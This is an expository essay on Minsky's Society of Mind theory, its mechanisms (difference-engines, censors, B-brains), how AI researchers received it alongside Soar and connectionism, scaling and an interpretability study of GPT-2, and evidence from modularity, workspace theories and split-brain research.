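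The managers must also group the right agents. If one manager covered Tall and Confined and produced nothing when they disagreed, Thin alone would determine the answer, and the child would say that the tall jar held less. Minsky suggests that similarities between skills guide the grouping, and Tall and Thin are more alike than either is like Confined. He doesn't describe how a mind measures that similarity. Appearance and History can also conflict, as they might if a conjuror made the water rise without seeming to add any. Minsky concedes that this would paralyse the whole system unless it had further levels or alternatives, and mentions that adults can fall back on explanations such as "magic".

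### Difference-engines

Builder carries out fixed steps until the job is finished, but Minsky does not think this means it has a goal. In *Intentions*, he says a goal requires both persistence and some description of the outcome. A ball rolling downhill persists but contains no description of the bottom. A *difference-engine* has both. *Difference-Engines* traces the design to work that Newell, Shaw and Simon began in the late 1950s, which produced a program called the General Problem Solver.

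Minsky gives a simplified account of the difference engine in *Intentions and Goals*, part of his later book *The Emotion Machine*. The engine compares a description of the present situation with a description of the wanted one and lists the differences. It picks the most serious difference, applies a technique for reducing it, and compares again. Suppose the goal is a tower of three blocks and only one block is on the table. The engine detects that the tower is two blocks short and turns on whatever adds a block. If someone knocks the tower over, the next comparison finds a larger difference, and building resumes without a separate instruction to persist.

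Newell wanted the whole problem solver to be a single personality, but Minsky used the same kind of machine as a component. Singh suggests that one could read the theory as a society of difference-engines at every level. He adds that they could not all use the same mechanism, because different kinds of description must be compared in different ways. According to the glossary, a person's agencies may have different goals without the person being aware of it.

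Some parts of Minsky's society, such as difference-engines, can be subagents, even though Grasp is not one. Knowing a difference-engine's goal helps an observer predict what it will do after an interruption. Minsky thinks it is futile to ask whether such a machine "really" wants anything, because that distinction exists only in the observer's mind.

The design does not specify where the description of the wanted outcome comes from. Minsky's partial answer is attachment learning. When a parent or someone else the child is attached to praises or blames her, she changes which goals she pursues, whereas other learning mostly changes her methods. Her goals therefore depend on particular people as well as on what has worked.

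### Censors, suppressors and the B-brain

A difference-engine can choose a technique that makes things worse, so a mind needs to know what not to do. In *Suppressors*, Minsky describes an agent that recognises the mental state that came before a past mistake and blocks the action, so the person has to wait for another idea. A *censor* works earlier by intercepting states that usually lead to the bad idea. Minsky's example in *Correctors, Suppressors, and Censors*, from *The Emotion Machine*, is a flame. A suppressor would stop someone about to touch it, while a censor would keep the thought of touching it from occurring.

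Suppressors take up time, while censors take up memory. *Censors* explains that the further back a censor acts, the more routes to the unwanted state it must recognise. If, for illustration, every state had three possible predecessors, a censor would need to recognise 3 states to act one step early, 243 to act five steps early and 59,049 to act ten steps early. Minsky concludes that knowing what might go wrong isn't enough to solve a complex problem without a positive plan. A rough plan has to ignore small obstacles for a while, so too many censors can even prevent planning unless something suppresses them.

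The idea of mental censors comes from Freud, who held that jokes get forbidden thoughts past them. In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, Minsky (1980) observed that this explanation worked less well for nonsense jokes and argued that the different kinds of humour have more in common than Freud's theory allowed. Singh reports Minsky's view that a person laughing at a joke may be learning about a pitfall in ordinary reasoning.

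Minsky suspected that censors and similar agents make up a large part of the mind and that psychologists had neglected them because it is hard to study what people don't think. This difficulty may explain why there was so little evidence for his view, but it isn't a reason to accept it.

A censor guards against a particular mistake, but the mind can get stuck in a loop during any task. To deal with loops, Minsky proposes dividing the brain into an *A-brain*, which is connected to the outside world, and a *B-brain*, which is connected only to the A-brain. In *B-Brains*, he suggests that B could learn to recognise when A is repeating itself, confused or stuck in detail, and could respond by suppressing some of A's agents. He compares B to a management consultant who can assess a client's methods without knowing the client's profession. It is easy to program B to detect a loop, because it only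 has to store A's last few states and react when one of them recurs.

Because B has no information about A's goals, it may mistake useful but repetitive work, such as adding up a long column of numbers, for a loop and interrupt it. Minsky suggests that the person would experience this as boredom. He also warns that the system could become unstable if A and B monitored each other too closely. A C-brain could monitor B, and so on for as many levels as the mind can use.

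### The self and self-control

A B-brain gives a mind some knowledge of its own activity. Minsky calls such a system partly "self-aware", but he does not equate any of its parts with a self. In the glossary, he calls the belief that a person's thoughts and decisions come from one centre of control the *single-agent fallacy*. He objects mainly that a central self with no parts explains nothing, while one with parts raises the homunculus problem again.

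Minsky gives several reasons why people still believe in a single self. A person has one body, which can't be in two places at once, and other people need to know whom to hold responsible. It is also hard to think two similar thoughts at the same time, because they require the same agencies. These are good reasons for treating a person as one thing in daily life, but they do not show that the mind has a centre.

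Minsky nevertheless thinks the idea of a self is useful. A plan that takes years will fail if the agencies carrying it out can be switched off whenever something more attractive comes along. In *The Conservative Self*, he argues that one function of the self is to keep people from changing too rapidly. Each person has images of what they are and ideals of what they ought to be, and these limit later changes of mind. In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, he calls the sense of self a constructed illusion "of great and practical value", maintained by machinery that keeps a person's self-images coherent.

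In Minsky's view, images and ideals of the self are structures in the brain with real effects, even though the single controller they depict does not exist. But his argument shows only that something must keep long-term plans steady. Slow-changing goals might do that without any picture of a single self, and he gives no evidence that the picture adds to their effect.

Because no agency rules the others, self-control has to be indirect. Minsky describes getting sleepy while trying to work on a problem. He imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his annoyance kept him working for a while. Challenger had never been interested in that sort of problem. In the version in *Emotional Exploitation*, Challenger was a close friend in a different field with whom Minsky had recently argued.

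Minsky explains the episode with three agencies, called Work, Anger and Sleep. Work cannot turn off Sleep or directly turn on Anger, but it can arouse a fantasy that turns on Anger, and Anger then counteracts Sleep. *Emotion* compares Work's use of Anger to using a stick to reach something. Minsky calls it *exploitation* when one agency uses another without understanding it, and he considers this the most common relationship between agencies. In *Exploitation* he argues that no higher-level agency could achieve a complex goal if it had to deal with every nerve and muscle.

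Minsky gives an evolutionary explanation for why Work cannot switch off Sleep directly. If it could, people would wear out their bodies, and a species that could switch off hunger would soon die out. The explanation is plausible, and it would also explain why so many tricks of self-control fail. Economists have since modelled similar conflicts between long-term and short-term interests. The Challenger story, however, is weak evidence for the three agencies. It is one man's report of his own thoughts, and in his glossary Minsky calls introspection a myth if it means directly perceiving how one's mind operates.

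### Do the managers bring back the inner ruler?

Minsky's theory rejects the homunculus, but many of its agents manage other agents. Whether these managers bring the homunculus back depends on how much each has to understand. The agent Appearance responds to two inputs and needs no concept of water. The agent Play keeps control until an inhibiting signal becomes stronger than its own. A B-brain that detects loops only compares states. None of these has the abilities the theory is trying to explain, so they do not start a regress.

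On Minsky's account in *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, a mind can settle a difficult choice without any part of it understanding both options. He considers someone choosing between a house with a mountain view and one closer to work. Some processes imagine living in each house, and others compare the reactions. If no compelling reason emerges, the comparison could continue indefinitely, so a supervisory agency may stop it because it has taken too long. The choice is then whichever house is ahead at that moment. The person says "I decided to" without knowing how the choice came about.

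The managers need not form a single chain of command. See may need Move to shift a block to find out whether another is hidden behind it, and Move needs See to check for obstacles. Each works for the other, so neither can be permanently in charge. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Minsky began to say that the mind must have a "command and control hierarchy" but immediately corrected himself with "or not hierarchy". He added that different parts have to know when they are doing badly, or else have critics.

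Some of the work Minsky assigns to managers is harder to reduce to simple signals. A B-brain is supposed to make the A-brain remember activities that B considers good, but *B-Brains* does not explain how B could judge this without knowing A's goals. Singh's version of non-compromise has a similar gap, because a manager must already know a good deal about a problem to pick, from hundreds of agents, the one whose perspective makes the conflict disappear. Experience could perhaps supply that knowledge, as it supplies the links in a K-line, but someone would have to show how.

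This difficulty doesn't arise if a deadlocked agency just loses strength, because no manager has to choose a successor. But the agency that takes over may not help with the problem. For Builder and Wrecker that hardly matters, since the child can come back to her blocks after a meal. With the water jars, control has to pass to an agent that can answer the question, and the child gets the right answer only because she already has Appearance and History. The theory still has to explain how she acquired them, and Papert's principle only hints at how.

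## How AI researchers received the theory, 1986 to 2006

*The Society of Mind* was very popular, but few AI researchers tried to build the mind it describes. In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of it, by Michael Dyer, Matthew Ginsberg, George Reeke and Stephen Smoliar, and a response by Minsky. Dyer worked on neural networks and programs that understand stories, and Ginsberg worked on logic in AI. Reeke was a neuroscientist who had built computer models of the brain with Gerald Edelman, and Smoliar reviewed two of Edelman's books for the same journal. Ginsberg's review was five pages long, Smoliar's, also titled *The society of mind* (1991), was twenty-two, and Minsky's response was twenty-six.

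In *Contemplating Minds*, Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik (1994) reprinted the exchange alongside the journal's reviews of rival theories. They put Minsky's book in a part called "Architectures of Interaction" and Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* in a part on symbolic models, which explain thinking as storing and manipulating symbols. The division is a little misleading, since Minsky's frames and difference-engines both came out of symbolic AI.

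### Frames in a neural network

Dyer's review discussed the technical problem of how a neural network could represent a frame. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numerical signals to one another, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Connectionism is the attempt to explain mental processes with such networks. Suppose a network has one unit for Jack, one for Mary and one for pushing. "Jack pushed Mary" and "Mary pushed Jack" both turn on all three. A frame distinguishes the two sentences because it has a separate terminal for each role, but a plain network has no equivalent of a terminal.

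Singh reports that Dyer offered several alternatives to Minsky's solution, including his own "parallel distributed semantic networks" and Lokendra Shastri's SHRUTI system. SHRUTI divides each short cycle of activity into time slots, and a person and a role belong together if their units fire in the same slot. For "Jack pushed Mary", Jack fires with the pusher role in one slot and Mary fires with the pushed role in the next. The network can also draw inferences this way. If a connection runs from the pushed role to a role for whatever moves, the second role picks up the timing of the first and fires with Mary, which represents the inference that Mary moved.

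SHRUTI bears on short-term memory, the largest gap in Minsky's account. Hearn later filled this gap by giving each agency a separate copy of itself for every role. SHRUTI needs no copies, but it can keep only a few things distinct at once because each cycle has a limited number of slots.

In his response, Minsky also makes a proposal about frames, but his is about how one agency passes them to another. He based it on his earlier theory that people explain an idea by building a second copy of it, with a word for each step. The receiving agency still needs to keep track of which roles Jack and Mary fill while it builds its copy, so a mechanism like SHRUTI's would be a useful addition to Minsky's scheme.

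### Mathematics, predictions and biology

The book contains little mathematics beyond a few calculations, such as those about random wiring, and it makes few predictions that an experiment could refute. The principle of non-compromise, for example, is hard to test because its versions differ on what follows a deadlock. A child who abandons her blocks for lunch fits one version, and a child who thinks of a better tower fits another. The theory would need to specify when each happens before anyone could test it.

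Minsky defended his informality in the year before the reviews appeared. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he complained that AI researchers had an "excessive concern with logical consistency and provability". He thought this concern would be proper eventually, but that the subject was still too immature for it. He also thought that researchers were wrong to imitate physics and that biology was a better model. Physicists look for a few principles behind many phenomena, he argued, but a brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and contains thousands of specialised subsystems.

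The appeal to biology is a reasonable warning against expecting a simple theory, but it gives much less support to the particular mechanisms in the book. Evolution could have produced thousands of subsystems that work quite differently from K-lines. In the same essay Minsky calls a polyneme a "hypothetical neuronal mechanism" and adds that the neural structures of different agencies need not occupy separate places in the brain. That may be true, but it means that a neuroscientist who found no separate region for Builder would not have refuted the theory.

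Philosophers also discussed the theory. Bernard Williams's review of the book is included in his collected *Essays and Reviews*. The chapter *Selfless Minds* presents the society of mind as a possible "middle way" in cognitive science because it allows for both self-organising networks and symbols processed one at a time. *Marvin Minsky*, a philosophy blogger's 2004 assessment on Conscious Entities, found the theory more convincing about unconscious processes than about conscious ones. Agents that resemble subroutines are a plausible account of how people move an arm without thinking about muscles, but a less plausible description of what thinking feels like.

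The same assessment identifies a more practical problem: getting beyond the world of toy blocks. Minsky relied on frames for this, which are ready sets of assumptions about familiar situations. Someone invited to a birthday party expects guests, presents and cake, and can behave sensibly without working everything out. However, common sense turned out to be much harder to write down systematically than AI researchers had expected. A frame is also useful only once the mind has chosen the right one, and a party that turns into a quarrel may need a frame that nobody prepared.

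### Soar's impasses and chunks

Newell, who had wanted the problem solver to be a single personality, published the main rival theory in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He argued that psychology had enough separate results and should try to explain them with one system. His candidate was Soar, a program he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird define an architecture as the fixed structure within which the mind's processing takes place. On this view, the architecture stays the same as a person's knowledge changes.

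Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. On each cycle, every rule whose conditions match the current situation fires, and together these rules propose actions and supply preferences among them. A fixed procedure then selects one action. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It then creates a subgoal to resolve it, and works on the subgoal with the same kinds of rules and selection procedure. A subgoal can reach its own impasse, which leads to another subgoal.

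Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One rule proposes moving A onto B and another proposes moving B onto C. Soar has no basis for choosing between them, so it reaches an impasse. Within the subgoal, it can try out each move on an internal model of the table. If A goes onto B first, it has to come off again before B can move, and the tower takes four moves. If B goes onto C first, the tower takes two. Soar therefore forms a preference for moving B first, which ends the impasse.

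*Chunking* then turns the result into a new rule. Soar traces which facts about the original situation contributed to the answer and makes these the conditions of the rule. Here the rule would be something like "if the goal is a tower of three and the blocks are all clear, put the middle block on the bottom one before moving the top one". The colours of the blocks didn't affect the answer, so they don't appear in the rule. The next time Soar is given such a problem, the rule fires immediately and there is no impasse.

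Minsky reviewed Newell's book in 1993 and found its theory surprisingly similar to his own. According to Singh, he compared chunking to the formation of K-lines, since both store the result of solving a problem so that it can be used later. He also compared impasses to the point at which conflict between agents causes a mental manager to call on different ones.

Soar does better on two matters that Minsky left open. A K-line attaches to every agent that was active, including those that did not help, like the oversized wrench in the paint analogy. Chunking leaves out the unhelpful ones because it follows the chain of facts that led to the result. Also, a mental manager needs information about which other agent to call on, whereas Soar can at least start searching for an answer without information about where it will come from. The K-line's advantage is that it can bring back the false starts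 and surprises of the earlier episode as well as its conclusion.

Minsky and Soar's developers still disagreed about what to look for when developing a theory of mind. Soar's developers wanted the smallest set of mechanisms that could support the widest range of thinking. Minsky, as Singh describes his view, thought any fixed set of mechanisms makes some kinds of thinking easy to program and others hard, so researchers should ask how to get several architectures to work together. A programmer could build a society of agents on top of Soar, but Singh notes that people who used Soar typically didn't. The disagreement is therefore partly about research strategy, and a successful program of either kind would not settle it.

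The philosopher Patrick Suppes complained in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992) that Newell's uniform treatment of problem solving left out too many details, and named language as a strong candidate for a separate module. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) contains a different objection, that Newell had not dealt with "irrelevant specification". A working program has to specify thousands of details, many of which are programming decisions with no psychological meaning. If the program behaves like a person, it is hard to tell which details are responsible. Soar had this problem because it was a working program, whereas Minsky's theory specified too little to be run at all.

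### Minsky's case for mixing symbols and networks

Minsky had a long and awkward history with neural networks. In the early 1950s he built the SNARC, which he describes in *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky* as the first connectionist neural network learning machine. When someone "rewarded" it, it made recently used pathways easier to use again. In 1969 he and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of a simple kind of network.

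The smallest example of such a limit is that no single-layer perceptron can fire when exactly one of two lights is on and stay off otherwise. The perceptron gives the lights weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and fires if the total weight of the lit ones exceeds a threshold *t*. It must stay off when both lights are off, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire for each light alone, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so it also fires when both lights are on.

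A second layer of units removes this difficulty. Conscious Entities says that Minsky and Papert were too negative because they judged the perceptron by its single-layer version. It adds that many people blame the book for the long neglect of neural networks that followed, but suggests that Minsky and Papert were largely expressing an opinion that was already widespread.

By 1990 neural networks were popular again, and Minsky argued that asking whether networks or symbols were better was "simply a wrong question". Symbolic programs could search systematically, rearrange the parts of a complicated situation and keep track of many subgoals. They did badly at tasks that combine many weak influences, such as recognising patterns or finding a relevant memory. Networks were good at those tasks but poor at parsing sentences, analysing causes and reasoning towards goals. Minsky thought they were also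 virtually unable to do more than one thing at a time, because they lacked the structure to maintain adequate short-term memories.

Minsky used this to explain why robots could assemble complicated machinery but could not help with housework. Factory conditions are constrained enough for precise rules, but the objects in a home are so varied that symbolic programs were too rigid to handle all the exceptions. Connectionists hoped to avoid rigidity by giving their networks as little structure as possible. Minsky pointed out that even a seemingly neutral network contains an assumption about which things count as similar, and that similarity depends on the goal. If two armchairs have the same shape but one is much heavier, they are equally good for sitting in but very different to carry upstairs.

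Minsky's remedy was to represent the same thing in several ways at once. He supposed that when a person hears "Mary gave Jack the book", one agency pictures the scene, another represents how it feels to hand something over, and others deal with the usual sequence of events in giving and with Mary's motives. If one line of thought gets stuck, the mind can switch to another. Polynemes, micronemes and paranomes would coordinate these representations. He suspected that three interacting parts controlled the paranomes: a long-range planner, a supervisor that could reason in something like natural language, and a censor with a record of past failures.

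Minsky's description of the two kinds of program fits what each could do at the time. His conclusion that they need to be combined is less certain, because he assumes that the weaknesses of networks were permanent. Combining them also requires managers that can select the right method for each problem, and he leaves the design of these managers to future research.

### Attempts to build the society

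Singh attributes the shortage of implementations partly to the way Minsky wrote. Minsky presents the theory in fragments, scatters the definite mechanisms through the text, and singles them out only in the glossary. Singh also thinks the theory was ahead of its time. AI was breaking up into dozens of subfields with different technical languages, and few researchers felt able to work on learning, language, perception and action together.

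Researchers built some parts of the theory. Jaime Carbonell's derivational analogy (1983) came directly from the K-line theory. To work on a new problem, a program using this method retrieves the whole search that solved an old one, including the branches that failed, and works through that search again. Researchers in case-based reasoning later studied how a program should find, adapt and store such records, which Minsky had largely left open. But Singh knew of no one who had combined these methods with a connectionist network to make literal K-lines.

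Blackboard systems combine different methods by having separate programs read from and add to a shared store of partial results. This can work for a few programs. Singh writes that nobody had built a system with hundreds, because most of the programs would be unable to interpret one another's entries and the system would need some way to decide which should act next. The Cyc project focused on common sense instead, and by 2003 it had collected more than a million facts and rules. It divides them into "microtheories" that may contradict one another, somewhat like agencies. It contained far more knowledge about drinking water and darkness than about how to learn or notice a mistake in its own reasoning, so in Minsky's terms it was mostly an A-brain.

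Rodney Brooks designed a language for programming robots as networks of simple elements. Hearn made the most literal attempt to implement the theory. For his 2001 master's thesis, he built a simulated robot controlled by polynemes, pronomes and trans-frames, which he believed was the first attempt to take many of the book's ideas about architecture at face value. He acknowledged that he had coded the networks by hand in C++, that the simulated world was very simple, and that the robot's behaviour was fairly rudimentary.

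Hearn's K-line language was meant to make such work easier. Ordinary programming languages are best suited to running steps one after another, but a society of mind needs thousands of small programs that run together. In his language they would do so automatically, while ordinary features such as arithmetic would no longer be built in. He planned to test it on creatures in a two-dimensional world, where they would learn to walk, carry things and communicate. He completed his doctoral thesis in 2006 on a different subject, the mathematics of games and puzzles.

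Singh had pointed out that any such language would face a difficulty, because K-lines are easy to program but nobody had found good higher-level concepts for describing whole agencies in a form that a computer could translate into K-lines. EM-ONE, the architecture he described in his 2005 doctoral thesis, started at the higher level. It contains a library of short stories about everyday physical and social situations, and procedures called critics that use these stories to deal with problems. Some critics respond to trouble in the outside world, such as a misunderstanding between two simulated characters who are building a table. Others respond to mistakes by the first set. EM-ONE showed that a program could organise reflection on its own reasoning in this way, at least in a small simulated world, but it did not show that anything like intelligence emerges from mindless parts, because Singh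 had written the stories and critics himself.

### What *The Emotion Machine* changed

In his second book on the subject, *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky mostly replaced the word "agent" with "resource", because many readers had taken an agent to be something like a person, able to act independently and cooperate. He had never meant this, although some of his own writing, including the "sub-persons" of the 1976 draft, had encouraged that reading.

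The book also gives emotions a larger role. Minsky treats an emotional state as a way of thinking, which a mind enters by turning some of its resources on and others off. Singh, who described the theory while Minsky was still writing, explains that K-lines had become the selectors of these states. When someone becomes afraid, for example, a selector can change which goals have priority, which memories come to mind and which strategies the person tries.

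A mind changes its way of thinking when a critic recognises a type of problem and activates a selector for a way of thinking that is likely to help. This partly repairs the account of conflict in *The Society of Mind*, which did not explain how a manager finds the right agent to break a deadlock. The manager now needs only a link from a kind of problem to a kind of response, which a mind could learn from experience. The mind still has to recognise what kind of problem it has, which can be the hardest part.

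Minsky also extended the division between A-brain and B-brain. Singh lists six levels, from simple reactions through deliberation and reflection to self-ideals, each responding to problems in the levels below it. These changes clarify the large-scale organisation of the mind but add little detail to the small-scale mechanisms that Hearn had found underspecified.

### The objection from scale

The largest advances in AI after 2006 came from an approach Minsky had warned against. From about 2012, researchers found that neural networks with a fairly uniform design kept improving when trained on more data with more computing power. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 that repeats nearly the same layer many times. They can parse sentences, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and they can do many of the tasks Minsky thought networks were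 badly suited to.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly outperformed systems built on researchers' own ideas about how minds work. Sutton agrees with Minsky that the contents of minds are enormously complex. From this he concludes that people should stop trying to design those contents and should build only the methods that can discover them, chiefly search and learning.

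This is strong evidence against the claim that designers have to supply the diversity. It is weaker evidence that a designed society would have failed, since nobody ever built one on a comparable scale. The networks' success also depended on design as well as scale. Minsky had complained, among other things, that networks lacked adequate short-term memory, and transformers have a component called attention that lets the network use information from earlier in the text. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a systematic search through possible moves, much like the mixture Minsky recommended in 1990.

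Minsky's defenders can also reply that training may produce different mechanisms inside a uniform network. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 144 attention heads, small components that all have the same design and move information between words. The researchers found that 26 of them were mainly responsible for performing this task, and sorted these into seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the answer. A few make the correct answer less likely. When the researchers disabled the main copying heads, backup heads did some of the copying instead.

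These heads are simple agents in Minsky's sense, and nothing about them suggests that any has goals of its own. Their specialisation supports his view that a capable system contains many different small processes, although the evidence comes from one task in one small model. The heads communicate differently from his agents. They all read from and add to the same running list of numbers for each word, which is more like a blackboard than like his agencies with their private languages. Singh thought a blackboard could not serve hundreds of agents that didn't understand one another's entries. Training avoids that problem by adjusting all the heads together, so that each learns to use what the others add.

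## What studies of the human mind say about its parts

Minsky's theory is about human minds, but he tested very little of it on people. Experiments on related ideas by psychologists, neurologists and economists give much stronger evidence for specialised parts than for subagents. To show that a part of the brain is specialised, an experimenter has to find a job that only that part does. Showing that the part is a subagent requires finding behaviour that is easier to predict by assuming the part has beliefs and goals separate from the rest of the person's.

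### Modules, a workspace and multiple drafts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983, three years before Minsky's book. He argued that perception and the early stages of understanding language depend on modules, which work fast and automatically on one kind of input. A module also cannot use most of what the person knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer, because the visual module cannot use that knowledge.

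Fodor concluded that central thought is not divided in this way, because anything people know may be relevant when they decide what to believe. A juror, for example, may realize that a witness is lying because she knows the train timetables. Fodor was pessimistic about explaining central thought. Minsky divides the whole mind, whereas on Fodor's account a person has many perceptual specialists but a single believer, which leaves little room for subagents.

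The block-copying robot at MIT poses a problem for the view that vision is sealed off from the rest of the mind, because the robot needed more than its camera to make out shapes. Fodor could reply that a visual module may contain some knowledge of its own but lacks access to what the rest of the mind knows.

The psychologist Bernard Baars also divided the mind into specialists. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), he proposed that many specialized unconscious processes compete for access to a *global workspace*, which holds very little information at a time and broadcasts it to all the other processes. Suppose a driver is chatting when a child runs into the road. The visual processes that detect the child win the competition, and the broadcast lets other processes stop the conversation, press the brake and store a memory of the scene. On this theory, being conscious of the child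 means having that information in the workspace.

Baars drew on blackboard systems, and his theory shares the difficulty Singh saw in them, because a broadcast helps only the specialists that can interpret it.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett argues that there is no single place in the brain where information comes together and becomes conscious. In his *multiple drafts* model, many processes interpret and revise information at the same time. One of his main examples is an experiment in which a red spot lights up briefly, followed a fraction of a second later by a green spot a short distance away. People report seeing a single spot that moves and changes colour about halfway across, even though the brain has no information about the green until the second spot appears. The brain might delay the experience until it has information about both spots, or people might see two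 separate spots and then remember them falsely as one moving spot. Dennett argues that no evidence could decide between these explanations and that there is no fact about which one is right.

These theories make different predictions. Fodor's implies that knowledge will not correct an illusion, and that no injury will destroy a person's reasoning about one subject alone, because central thought does not handle different subjects in different places. If Baars is right, whatever a person is conscious of should be available to speech, memory and both hands together. Dennett's model implies that what people report will depend on when and how someone asks, and that the brain has no sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious processing. Minsky's theory allows agencies to be in different states at once, so even in deliberate thought, one part of a mind could act on something that another part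 cannot access.

Of these theories, only the workspace theory has had a large direct test. A team spent seven years comparing its later neural version with integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system unifies its information. According to SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, the team found too little sustained connection at the back of the brain to support integrated information theory, and too little evidence at the front to support the workspace theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said no single experiment was going to refute either theory, because their assumptions are so different and the experimental methods so coarse.

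### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres, as a last resort against severe epilepsy. The operation comes close to an experiment on whether one mind can become two. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and receives the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that the workspace theory predicts two independent conscious agents if the hemispheres no longer exchange information on a massive scale.

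In daily life the patients don't look like two agents. *A little history goes a long way* describes Roger Sperry, who began the modern research, as puzzled by reports that the surgery had so little noticeable effect. He and his colleagues therefore designed tests that sent information to only one hemisphere, and used them first on cats and monkeys.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported the best-known human case in 1978. They showed a teenage boy, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, so that each hemisphere received one picture. They asked him to point to related pictures, and his right hand chose a chicken while his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and a shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so it gave an explanation that fitted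 the information it had, apparently without any sense of guessing.

Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes up reasons for behaviour that began elsewhere in the brain. The case gives some support to Minsky's view that people know little about their own decisions. It also makes people's accounts of their own inner voices, including Minsky's story about Professor Challenger, weaker evidence.

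The chicken and shovel test shows that two parts of a brain can act on different information, but not that they have different goals, since P.S. was using both hands to do what the experimenter asked. Another test of P.S. gave slightly better evidence of different goals. His right hemisphere could spell, which is unusual, and when Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked it what job he wanted, his left hand arranged letters to spell "automobile race". He said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman. If each hemisphere had kept to its own answer over time and acted on it, an observer would have had good reason to treat them as two subagents. One answer from each hemisphere of one boy is much weaker evidence, because many teenagers with intact brains also want more than one career.

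Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard picture in 2017. They tested two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared in either half of the visual field, but who could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. De Haan and colleagues, a group that included Pinto and some of his critics, describe another result from these tests, in which one patient was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left and much better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. This was true whether the patient answered in speech or with either hand. As Oxford University Press (2017) summarised this interpretation, one agent sees everything and controls the whole body, but the two streams of visual information remain separate.

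The same behaviour could come from two agents that coordinate well, and de Haan and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Surgeons leave the connections beneath the cortex intact, and these may carry some information between the hemispheres. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a 2024 brain-imaging study, gives this some support, because some networks of activity still spanned both hemispheres after surgery, probably through these deeper routes. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may pass hints to the other through slight movements of the eyes or face, which researchers call cross-cueing. This would explain quite well why patients can locate things that they cannot compare, because a glance to the left can reveal that a flash was on the left, but no glance could convey the details of an unfamiliar picture.

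A later experiment with one of Pinto's patients, DDC, is open to both interpretations. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that he was very bad at matching two shapes across the midline, though he felt sure of his answers. He could combine information from both sides when the task forced him to work in deliberate steps. The researchers suggest that the surgery removed a fast, automatic route and left a slow, conscious one. A sceptic would answer that slow steps also leave more time for cues.

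In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, published in December 2025, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, tested four new patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, and the fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one task, an experimenter touched a finger of the blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the same place either on that hand or on the other one. Guessing would be right a quarter or a fifth of the time, depending on the version of the task.

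| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

TJ said she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand, though she had located every touch on that hand when she could use it to answer. Her left hand made the right gesture in 4 of 12 trials when someone told her what to do, but in all 9 when she could copy the experimenter. She could not arrange patterned blocks with her right hand, and claimed that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then completed most of the patterns quickly. This anecdote resembles the shovel story from almost fifty years earlier.

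Bekir and colleagues report no sign of Pinto's unified control and conclude that cross-cueing may explain his results. Their evidence that touch does not cross between the hands is good, particularly for TJ. It is weaker as a reply to Pinto, because they did not repeat his central experiment, in which patients respond to the same visual stimulus with each hand and in speech. Some of the tests were also very short. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, which they count as a failure because someone with a one-in-five chance of guessing each object would get at least three right about 6% of the time. One more correct answer would have counted as a success. NR was also tested only six months after surgery and TJ less than three years after, while the patients in the older studies had had many years to learn to pass cues.

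The researchers expected the centimetre of corpus callosum BT had left to carry only vision, but he did well on every task. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that scans of his brain by the same group looked normal, with the two hemispheres fully synchronised, although he had lost most of the roughly 250 million fibres the corpus callosum ordinarily contains. His brain had had six years to reorganise. PsyPost's *a severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* notes the very small number of participants, and all the evidence here about partial surgery comes from BT. But if the finding holds, two large parts of a brain can work as one with relatively few connections between them. The amount of connection between parts would then be a poor guide to whether they form one agent.

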